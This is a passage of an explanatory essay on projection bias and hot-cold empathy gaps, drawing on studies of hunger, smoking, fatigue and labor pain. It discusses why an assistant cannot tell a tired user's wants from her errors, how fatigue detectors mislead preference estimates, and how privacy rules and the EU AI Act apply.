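| 0 (no bias) | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| 0.3 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | +0.1 | −1.1 |
| 1 | +1.0 | −2.0 |

Rested Ana names the wrong dish for a tired evening only if α is above two thirds, while tired Ana names the wrong dish for a rested evening if α is above one third. Published estimates of α include 0.31 to 0.50 for catalog orders of winter clothing and 0.27 to 0.53 for tedious work. In that range, rested Ana always names the right dish and tired Ana often doesn't. This favors asking her when she is rested, but only because her preference is stronger when she is tired. If she preferred salad by 2 when rested and pizza by 1 when tired, the thresholds would swap.

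Ana can still make bad commitments when rested. Suppose she has to choose one dish for a whole month, and her two wants can be measured on the same scale. Pizza is the better choice if she will be tired on more than a third of the evenings. With α at 0.5, she will choose salad when rested unless she expects to be tired on more than two thirds of them. When tired, she will choose pizza no matter how few of the evenings she will be tired.

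The second error matters more when an offer is repeated. Suppose Ana will be tired on only a quarter of evenings, so a month-long pizza subscription would be a mistake, and she turns it down whenever she is rested. If an app offers it every evening, one tired evening is enough for her to sign up. Loewenstein and colleagues predict that people will buy too many durable goods for this reason, since they usually get many chances to buy but find a purchase harder to undo. An assistant that treats the subscription as evidence of a lasting taste for pizza would repeat Ana's mistake.

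The formula assumes that people know which way their wants will change and misjudge only by how much. Loewenstein and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all the evidence they reviewed. Noise may be an exception, because people expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated. The researchers also admit that a single α for every state is too simple, since someone who has often been thirsty but has never been addicted to cocaine may predict thirst much better than addiction.

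### Snacks chosen a week ahead

The office snack experiment described earlier also allows a comparison of the errors in each direction. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) studied 200 employees in Amsterdam, 50 for each combination of choosing time and delivery time. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. In the table, "hungry" means late afternoon and "full" means just after lunch.

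| State when choosing | Chose an unhealthy snack to eat when hungry | Chose an unhealthy snack to eat when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

These percentages are from Loewenstein and colleagues, and a table of counts in the original paper differs by two points in two of the cells. Loewenstein and colleagues treat 78% and 26% as the true preferences when hungry and when full, because people choosing for the state they were already in had the least to imagine. By that standard, full people chose too few unhealthy snacks for a hungry afternoon, and hungry people chose too many for a time when they would be full. The choice rule then gives an α of about 0.44 for full people and 0.31 for hungry people. Chance could explain the difference between these values, and Read and van Leeuwen concluded that the two gaps were about equal.

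The Association for Psychological Science describes a later laboratory experiment by Geoffrey Fisher and Antonio Rangel in *Our Estimates of Food Value Run “Hot” and “Cold”*. Hungry and full people bid money for foods to eat in one state or the other. Here too, hungry bidders overvalued food they would eat when full by about as much as full bidders undervalued food they would eat when hungry. The errors came from how tasty they expected the food to be and how much taste mattered to them, while healthiness seemed to play no role. Reminding Ana about her health might therefore do little to improve her forecast.

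Some of the difference in the Amsterdam results could come from tiredness rather than hunger. Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day, and office workers at half past four are closer to the end of the working day as well as further from lunch. An effect of tiredness would make the experiment more relevant to Ana but harder to interpret.

The experimenters returned a week later, pretended not to know what anyone had chosen, and let everyone choose again. Of the people who had picked fruit, 82% of those who were hungry and 62% to 69% of those who were full now took something else. Hardly anyone switched to fruit. Even among people who were full both times, the share taking an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to about 70%.

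An empathy gap can't explain that rise, because these people had chosen in the same state in which they would eat. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. They knew what they wanted and were willing to exercise self-control next week, but not now. So even an assistant that waited until Ana was in the right state would get different answers about tonight and next Tuesday. The rise also makes it less clear that 26% is the true preference of someone who is full. If the snack people finally took counts as what they wanted, every group underestimated its appetite for chocolate and crisps.

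### Craving and self-control

Many smokers have years of experience with craving but don't seem to be good at predicting it. Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues studied 98 smokers in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (2008). According to Cancer Research UK's *Nicotine cravings hit harder than people imagine* (2008), the participants smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, and the researchers induced craving with 12 hours of abstinence. One group predicted, during a session of strong craving, how much they would value smoking in a second such session. Another group made the same prediction while their craving was low. A third group attended only a high-craving session, for comparison. Only the smokers who predicted while their craving was low underestimated how much they would value smoking.

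Surveys over longer periods seem consistent with this, but they are harder to interpret. Nordgren cites a study of high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day. Only 15% expected to be smoking five years later, but 43% were. Among those who smoked a pack a day, 30% expected to continue, but over 70% did. Nobody compared students who were craving a cigarette with students who weren't, so general optimism would explain these numbers just as well.

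People who underrate an impulse may also overrate their ability to resist it, an error that Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2009) call the restraint bias in their paper of the same name. In an experiment that also appears in Nordgren's thesis, 79 people entering or leaving a cafeteria each chose one of seven snacks. They could eat it at any time, but if they brought it back uneaten after a week, they could keep it and receive four euros. People who had just eaten felt more in control of their hunger and chose a more tempting snack than hungry people did. Only 39% of them returned the snack, compared with 60% of the hungry people.

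The difference in returns narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and people arriving for lunch may differ from people leaving it. Another experiment avoided the second problem by changing people's beliefs directly. *Step away from the cookie jar!* (Jarrett, 2009) describes how researchers gave student smokers a fake test of impulse control, then offered them money to watch the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking. The reward was larger if they accepted more temptation. Students told they had strong self-control were more likely to hold a cigarette throughout the film instead of leaving it on the desk, and more likely to give in. So a user who feels sure at noon that she won't want to order late at night may leave the app on her phone because of that confidence.

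The same blindness can affect how people judge their past actions. In experiments that Nordgren describes, people performed tasks while fatigued or in another hot state, and later explained their performance. Those still in the hot state blamed it, while those no longer in it put more of the blame on their own character. A related study of about 300 dieters found that the hungrier they were when asked, the more satisfied they were with the past week's dieting. The study did not manipulate hunger, so the hungrier dieters may simply have eaten less that week. Still, if Ana reviews the orders she placed while tired on a Sunday morning, she may blame a lack of willpower for choices she would have blamed on exhaustion that night. Her disapproval would then rest partly on a poor memory of how tired she felt.

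### Predictions about fatigue

Nordgren had 72 students memorize either 5 or 30 nine-digit numbers, then rate their control over mental fatigue and plan their studying for the following semester. Those who had memorized 30 numbers rated their control at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the others. They also planned to leave 52.7% of their work until the last week, compared with 59.4% for the others.

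The experiment shows only that the two groups disagreed, as Nordgren acknowledges, because nobody checked how well the students later coped. The researchers interpret the disagreement as the fresher students underrating fatigue, but the students who had just memorized 30 numbers may have been too pessimistic. Their task took about 20 minutes, and the large replications of ego depletion studies suggest that such short efforts hardly weaken self-control.

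In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), 100 participants chose, over seven weeks, how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. People who had just finished some tasks wanted 4% to 12% fewer than people who had not yet started. Their tiredness at the time seems to have influenced how much work they wanted in general.

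Participants also wanted 10% to 12% fewer tasks when the work was to start immediately than when it was for any future date, and they anticipated at most 24% of this difference. People planning while fresh were therefore likely to sign up for more work than they would want on the day, while people planning when tired would sign up for less and might, by luck, come closer to what they would want. An assistant that always followed a user's rested plans could therefore schedule too much work.

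Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, compared people's predictions with what they later did. Online workers counted how often a symbol appeared in a grid of 150 characters. Each round took about 75 seconds. After 5 rounds, 298 of the workers predicted how many extra rounds they would agree to do for $3 once they had completed 20. On average, they predicted 22 but agreed to 17. Almost a third overestimated by enough to lose a bonus for accuracy.

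Some of this error came from inexperience, because after 5 rounds nobody had yet felt what 20 were like. But the bonus for sticking to predictions should have made the error smaller. Participants were also tired from about 25 minutes of dull work rather than a full day, so the size of the error may not carry over to Ana's evenings. The direction does match the other experiments, though, and the sample is larger than in most of them.

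### Pain relief in labor

In childbirth, the person in the hot state may know more. Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked women about anesthesia before, during and after labor. Nordgren recounts that most who had intended to go without it changed their minds once labor began. Women who had given birth before were just as likely to change their minds. After the birth, preferences moved back toward avoiding anesthesia.

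Going by the preference the women held most of the time, they should have gone without pain relief. But they asked for it during labor, the only time they could feel the pain they were deciding about. Under Bernheim's test, which counts a choice as a mistake if it rests on a misunderstanding, the earlier plan is more likely to be the mistake, at least for women who already had some experience of labor. This is the opposite of the usual assumption that a choice made calmly corrects one made in the heat of the moment.

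A woman is a better judge of some things before labor than during it, when she has little time to ask about side effects and may forget reasons that mattered to her earlier. A doctor who simply discarded her earlier plan would also ignore a risk. Kuipers and van Beeck (2022), in *Predictors associated with low-risk women’s pre-labour intention for intrapartum pain relief*, warn that women whose intentions for pain relief go unmet may feel worse about the birth afterward.

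Some women avoid the conflict by planning for both possibilities. In interviews for *Women's expectations about birth, requests for pain relief in labor* (2023), one first-time mother was keen to avoid an epidural, an injection that numbs the lower body, but said she would use it if necessary. If she later asks for one, she is following her plan and hasn't made a wrong prediction. A researcher who recorded only that she hoped to avoid an epidural would conclude that she had changed her mind. The conditional rule suggested earlier for Ana's dinners has the same advantage, because Ana doesn't have to predict how much she will want the pizza.

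### Judging for other people

Designers and annotators also have to guess what people want when those people are in a different state from their own. For example, an annotator at the start of a shift may compare answers to a question that an exhausted user typed at midnight. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch tested this kind of guess with the same counting task. Their experiments had 1,566 participants in total.

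Workers did either 5 or 20 rounds of a task, then said how many more they would do for a bonus. A separate group, the predictors, did the same task and guessed the workers' average answer. The predictors knew how many rounds the workers had completed and earned money for accuracy. The table shows how many rounds workers would do per dollar, with "fresh" meaning 5 rounds and "tired" meaning 20.

| Predictors | Workers | Average guess | Actual average |
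|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Fresh | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Tired | Tired | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Fresh | Tired | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Tired | Fresh | 8.4 | 10.6 |

People guessed well about workers in the same state as themselves. Fresh predictors overestimated tired workers' willingness by 50%, expecting almost the same willingness from them as from fresh workers. Predictors who made their first guess when tired underestimated fresh workers' willingness by 21%.

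Inexperience explains part of the first error, because fresh predictors had not yet done 20 rounds. It can't easily explain the second, since every tired predictor had recently been fresh. The strongest evidence comes from people who guessed about fresh workers twice. Their first guess, made while fresh, was accurate on average. After 15 more rounds, which only tired them and took away no information, they lowered their guess by about 19%, and the number of guesses close enough to earn the bonus fell by about 26%.

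The exact numbers are uncertain for two reasons. First, the fresh workers were answering about a $2 bonus and the tired workers about a $3 one, and people generally do fewer rounds per dollar as the total rises. By one of the researchers' rough calculations, this alone could have lowered the figure from 10.6 to 8.7, about half of the drop. The difference in bonuses doesn't undermine the comparison between fresh and tired predictors, who answered the same questions. Second, the estimated size of the bias depends on what one assumes about how burdensome effort is. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch estimated that tired predictors gave their own willingness to work a weight of 0.23 under one assumption and 0.41 under another.

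People predicted their own wants better than other people's. Fresh workers overestimated their own later willingness by 30%, while fresh predictors were off by 50% about others. The researchers caution that the two figures may include different amounts of plain uncertainty. Even so, the difference is some reason to prefer Ana's imperfect forecast to a rested designer's idea of what tired people want.

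The result also complicates the case for removing tired annotators. A tired annotator may well misjudge which answer suits an alert user, but if many of the users are exhausted, that annotator may be the better judge of how long an answer they can bear to read. A developer could ask people at the end of their working day to rate answers for users at the end of theirs. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch recommend matching states in this way for forecasters in general. Matching would help only in judging what tired people want, because a tired annotator may still miss a factual error that would harm a user in any state.

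Language models could make the same mistake when developers use them to simulate users or predict their ratings, because the models learn from people's descriptions of states those people weren't in when they wrote. A developer could conveniently test this with the counting task by giving a model the predictors' instructions and checking whether its guesses for tired workers are too close to its guesses for fresh ones. The developer could then describe the model itself as fresh or tired and see whether its guesses change, as the human predictors' guesses did.

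### How firm the evidence is

Researchers have reported empathy gaps in many areas. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* (2013) lists studies of thirst, embarrassment, social pain and heroin craving, among others. Loewenstein co-authored several of these studies as well as the formula, so they are not fully independent evidence. Many used small samples.

At least one finding of projection bias has been disputed. Acland and Levy reported the bias in a 2015 study of gym attendance, but März argued in 2019 that the change in behavior their result depended on disappears under a more suitable estimation method. If people's wants didn't change, the study can't show that they mispredicted a change.

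Evidence from real purchases is more encouraging but has more than one possible explanation. People in China were more likely to buy health insurance on days with heavy air pollution, and more likely to cancel during the cooling-off period if the air cleared. In the United States, people bought more convertibles on sunny days. Buyers may have judged the product's future value by that day's weather, or the weather may have brought the product to mind. Under either explanation, an assistant can learn more from the purchase about conditions that day than about what the buyer will want over years of use.

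The evidence that people misjudge what they want in another state is probably strongest for hunger, where separate teams found errors in both directions, and for short spells of tedious work. Extending this finding to tiredness after a full working day is still an extrapolation.

### Whom to ask about what

When Ana is tired, she knows how much effort she can face and how good a hot pizza would be at that moment. When she is rested, she can better judge what she can afford each month and how she wants to feel next spring, though she doesn't lose that knowledge when tired. She is least reliable when she is in one state and estimates how strong her wants are in the other. The assistant can often avoid asking her for such estimates by asking about tonight's dinner tonight and learning about tired evenings from the orders she places then.

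Sometimes a forecast is all it has. Suppose Ana is expecting a baby and has hardly ever used the app when tired. Rested, she says that she will probably want pizza a little more than salad, which corresponds to a Δu of −0.5. If the assistant knew α, it could solve the formula for her true tired want:

u(tired) = (prediction − α × u(rested)) / (1 − α)

With α at 0.5, this gives (−0.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −2, the correct value. Published estimates of α for tedious work range from 0.27 to 0.53, which would give results from about −1.1 to −2.2, and nobody has measured α for Ana or for new parents choosing dinner. The assistant could still put pizza first on the nights when the baby keeps her up, because all of these results are negative. It should treat how strongly she wants pizza on those nights as unknown until she has placed some orders, but expect her to want it more than she said.

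## Whether a system can recognize the state and separate wants from errors

The assistant has to work out which of Ana's late orders she placed while tired, and whether tiredness changed what she wanted or made her choose badly. Better sensors could help it detect when she is tired, but not whether an order she placed while tired was a mistake, because different combinations of wants and errors produce exactly the same orders.

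### Why behavior alone can't separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this in general. They describe a person by a reward function, R, which is what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. Together these produce the policy, π, which is what the person does in every situation:

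p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so more observation can't help. Even then, every possible reward function R fits, because a planner that ignores R and always outputs π is compatible with any R. Someone with this planner would order the same dinners whether they loved salad or hated it.

The orders Ana places when tired show only that her total pull toward salad is −2, which means she orders salad 12% of the time. That pull could be a want of −2, or a want of +1 plus an error of −3. The table lists five explanations of her orders that all predict 73% salads when she is rested and 12% when she is tired.

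| Account of Ana | Rested (want, error) | Tired (want, error) | Dish she wants when rested | Dish she wants when tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness changes her wants | +1, 0 | −2, 0 | Salad | Pizza |
| Tiredness causes an error | +1, 0 | +1, −3 | Salad | Salad |
| Guilt distorts her rested orders | −2, +3 | −2, 0 | Pizza | Pizza |
| She wants neither and orders from habit | 0, +1 | 0, −2 | Neither | Neither |
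| She orders against her wants | −1, +2 | +2, −4 | Pizza | Salad |

Between them, the accounts recommend every possible combination of dishes. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does, some set of wants would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. For one dinner, an assistant that makes no further assumptions can't guarantee Ana a better result than choosing by coin toss.

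Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the wants. Some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure, such as that people want nothing and just act as they do, or that they want exactly whatever they do at each moment. Either takes only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behavior, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which every want is reversed and the planner pursues the reverse of those wants.

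For Ana, the account in which tiredness changes her wants is slightly simpler because it needs no errors. Simplicity gives no reason to choose between an error when she is tired and an error when she is rested, since each of those accounts has one want and one error of size 3.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complicated than absurd ones, and they support this with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify the strength of the effect for each good and each person. Likewise, a designer who knows that tiredness affects choices still needs to know how much it affects Ana's choice of dinner and how much it affects her choice of phone contract. Simplicity also depends on the programming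 language used to measure it. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but it would be shortest only because of the language chosen.

The methods that successfully inferred wants from biased behavior are consistent with this, because all of them, including joint inference, began with assumptions about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they specify what counts as a want or as roughly rational behavior. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions, but they can't have learned them from behavior alone.

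Even mild, plausible assumptions can conflict. Suppose one designer assumes that people usually pick what they want, whatever state they are in. This rules out an error of −3, since Ana would then get the dish she wants on only 12% of tired evenings, and leaves only the account in which her wants change. Another designer assumes that nobody's taste in food reverses between lunch and dinner, which rules out a change in wants and leaves an error in one of the two states. Neither designer can tell from Ana's orders which assumption is right.

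### Evidence that could break the tie

Regret, cancellations and stated wishes are behavior too, so the theorem covers them. They help only if the assistant assumes something about how they relate to what Ana wants.

If Ana says in the morning that she wishes she had ordered the salad, her regret doesn't show that her order was a mistake, because she would want salad when rested even if tiredness had really changed her wants the night before. Treating the regret as proof assumes that her later judgment is better. Under Bernheim's test, she would also have to name a misunderstanding, such as not having seen the salads. Regret while she is still tired would be better evidence, because her state would be the same except that she is no longer hungry.

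Reversing a choice can reveal more about a user's preferences than a remark does. On a tired night, Ana orders pizza for lunch the next day, then cancels it in the morning. If she is still rested at lunch, the cancellation suggests that the order was wrong for the state in which she would have eaten it. It isn't evidence about a pizza she orders and eats on the same night. The assistant also can't assume she approves of every order she keeps, since she may have forgotten about it or found it tedious to cancel.

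Ana might also state a general wish, such as "I want to eat less pizza." To put this wish ahead of her orders, the assistant has to assume that her words reflect her wants better than her purchases do, and that she was thinking of tired evenings when she said it. Relying on stated wishes can go badly wrong, as with the Amsterdam office workers who chose fruit for the following week and then took chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

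Known effects of a state could be more useful, particularly if the assistant can test them. Suppose research showed that tired people often overlook dishes farther down a menu. If Ana's want stays at +1, she would have to overlook the salad on 84% of tired evenings to order it only 12% of the time. The assistant could show her both dishes side by side:

- If her salad share rises to 73%, overlooking the salad explains her tired orders.
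- If it stays at 12%, her pull toward pizza has another cause.
- If it rises to 27%, she has a remaining Δu of −1 and was overlooking the salad 56% of the time.

This test assumes that overlooking a dish is an error, which few people would dispute, and that the new layout doesn't push her toward salad in some other way. If she is still drawn to pizza, the test can't show whether that is a want or a failure of self-control.

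### Signals of tiredness

The assistant has to know when Ana is tired before it can test anything. The time of day is the easiest signal because order logs already contain it. But the same hour affects morning and evening types differently, and someone ordering late may also be hungry or have been drinking. Ana's tiredness comes from work, so the length of her working day might be a better signal.

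Slower typing and more spelling mistakes could indicate fatigue, or that the user is holding a baby while typing. Short messages are ambiguous too, since users may have learned how much detail the assistant needs. A statement such as "I'm exhausted" is clearer, but many tired users won't make one. People may also respond slowly because a choice is hard or because someone is at the door. A slow response doesn't show that a judgment is poor either, as the Setswana annotators' speed made no difference to their agreement.

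Wearable devices measure the body more directly, but their readings also need interpreting. Mun, Wan and Janapa Reddi (2026) point out in *Affective Agent* that a raised heart rate could come from stress, exercise or coffee. Their system controls lighting, temperature and sound in a room. Every five minutes it summarizes signals from a wrist sensor, and separate classifiers estimate stress, mental load and thermal comfort. A small language model combines these estimates with the user's schedule and history, then decides whether to act, wait or abstain.

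On 1,600 simulated decisions, two versions of the system chose correctly 78% and 81% of the time, compared with 48% for a controller with fixed rules. Removing the memory from the first version lowered its score to 73%. These figures measure decisions about a room, and none of the classifiers detects fatigue. The simulator also supplied the correct answers, and Mun and colleagues leave testing with real users to future field studies. The models' confidence did not match their accuracy well, with an average gap of about 26 to 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for the fixed rules.

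The system starts with general defaults and treats a preference as learned only after at least 20 pieces of feedback and five days of activity. This prevents one bad evening from defining a user, but one bad week still could, because the rule doesn't require feedback from a mix of states. Even with Ana's usual mix, she would be tired for only about eight of 20 orders, giving her tired Δu a standard error of about 1.1. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out preference shifts between situations, so the tests don't show how the system would handle a user like Ana.

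The assistant could ask Ana whether she is worn out. Her answer would cover causes that no sensor can detect, though she may not want to say that she has been drinking. Asking every time would be tiresome, but answers from a sample of evenings could help the assistant check its other signals. If it asked about 20 of her 100 orders, she would have placed about eight of them while tired. That is enough to show that a detector is useless, but not to measure its accuracy precisely. If the detector caught 80% of tired orders, an estimate of that rate from eight orders would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

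### What detection errors do to the estimate

Suppose a detector catches 80% of the orders Ana places while tired and wrongly flags 20% of her rested ones. Out of 100 orders, it leaves 48 rested and 8 tired ones unflagged. If the assistant learns only from these, her salad share is

(48 × 0.731 + 8 × 0.119) / 56 = 0.644

and her estimated Δu is +0.59. This is the same result as giving every tired order a weight of 0.25, because the detector keeps a fifth of the tired orders and four fifths of the rested ones. An assistant that discards flagged orders therefore still gives some weight to tired ones, even if its designer wanted to exclude them completely.

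An assistant that keeps two sets of preferences would learn what Ana wants when she is tired from the flagged orders. Because these include 12 rested orders as well as 32 tired ones, it would estimate −0.91 instead of −2. The table shows how the same detector's results depend on how often she is tired.

| Orders placed tired | Flagged orders that are really tired | Estimate from unflagged orders (correct: +1) | Estimate from flagged orders (correct: −2) |
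|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | +0.92 | +0.17 |
| 40% | 73% | +0.59 | −0.91 |
| 95% | 99% | −1.23 | −1.93 |

If Ana is rarely tired, she was actually rested on most of the evenings when the detector flagged her as tired, so the assistant would list salad first even when she is tired. If she has a new baby and is nearly always tired, she was tired when she placed most of the orders the assistant assumes she made while rested, so it would list pizza first even when she is rested. A detector that works well for an average user can therefore reverse the list for others.

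In principle, the assistant can undo the mixing. Given the detector's error rates, it can use the salad shares in flagged and unflagged orders to set up two equations and solve for the two true shares. But the error rates must be right for Ana. Suppose the detector catches only 60% of her tired orders and flags 40% of her rested ones, but the correction uses the usual 80% and 20%. The corrected estimates would be about +0.3 when rested and −0.5 when tired, greatly underestimating how much her wants change between the two states.

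The calculation also assumes that, within each state, the chance of an order being flagged doesn't depend on what Ana ordered. If the detector treats pizza as a sign of tiredness, it would also remove pizza orders she made while rested, and the estimate of her rested preference for salad would be too high.

### What the inference reveals

A record of Ana's tired evenings could reveal that she works nights, has a new baby or sleeps badly. A record of orders she placed while drunk could reveal a drinking problem she has told nobody about. The assistant may need this information only to choose a dinner, but an employer or insurer could use it for something else.

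The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to some categories of data, including health data. It doesn't explicitly include emotion data, as Häuselmann, Sears and colleagues (2023) note in *EU law and emotion data*, so extra protection for a record of someone's state may depend on whether it reveals health information. Storing less data would reduce the privacy risk. Mun and colleagues keep all data on the user's device, and an assistant could delete each estimate of tiredness after updating Ana's preferences. Even a stored preference such as "pizza when tired" reveals less than a dated list of every evening she was tired.

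A system may also make more errors for some users than for others. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* quote the Act's warning that systems inferring emotions may produce discriminatory outcomes because emotional expression varies across cultures, across situations and within one person. The warning is about emotions and gives no error rates for fatigue, but a fatigue detector could have the same problem if its developers tested it mainly on people unlike Ana.

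A company could also use the detector to sell Ana things. Suppose it offers her pizza or salad. On randomly chosen evenings, she picks pizza 51% of the time. If the company makes the offer only on evenings the detector flags, that rises to 71%, and with perfect detection it would rise to 88%. So a detector that gives a poor estimate of Ana's wants can still be good enough to exploit her.

### What EU law covers

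The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but much of what an assistant might do with a tired user falls under neither rule. The current text, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes data about a person's behavior as well as their body.

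Under the European Commission's guidance, emotions don't include physical states such as pain or fatigue. Typing rhythm counts as biometric data, but the content of a written message doesn't. Inferring anger from a user's typing rhythm therefore counts as emotion recognition, but inferring anger from their words or fatigue from their typing doesn't. The guidance doesn't settle whether drunkenness is a physical state, but it probably is, since detecting that someone is sick doesn't count as emotion recognition.

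The EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets "workplace" to include contractors and virtual workspaces, so the ban should protect paid annotators. The Commission does not accept general monitoring of stress levels as a health or safety exception. A developer could therefore look for fatigue in annotators' typing without breaching this ban, but generally not for anxiety or boredom, even though any of these might affect their ratings. Data protection law would still apply.

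Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal but counts as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the obligations for such systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) state that the Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026 and require those who use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. A system that detects only fatigue would fall outside these rules too.

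The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so being tired or drunk for an evening doesn't qualify. The European Commission says even loneliness isn't covered, because anyone can experience it. The ban may apply if a company exploits an older person's reduced cognitive capacity, whether or not that person is also tired.

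Another ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It could protect a tired user, but only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The company doesn't have to intend the effect. An app that waits until Ana is exhausted and then misleads her into a ruinous loan might well meet these conditions, but an app that shows her a pizza at ten at night almost certainly doesn't. The European Commission says that short-lived and reversible effects may count as less significant unless they occur often, so repeated sales to tired users could be harder to judge.

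These bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, explains in its guidance *Prohibited practices* that authorities must assess each case individually and that the European Commission's interpretation isn't binding. An independent guide to the amendments, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, confirms that they didn't roll back any rule already in force.

Consumer law may better protect Ana from an unwanted subscription. The European Commission notes that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise wouldn't. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the practice changed anyone's behavior. But it would have to show that the practice was unfair, and offering a tired person a pizza subscription may not be enough.
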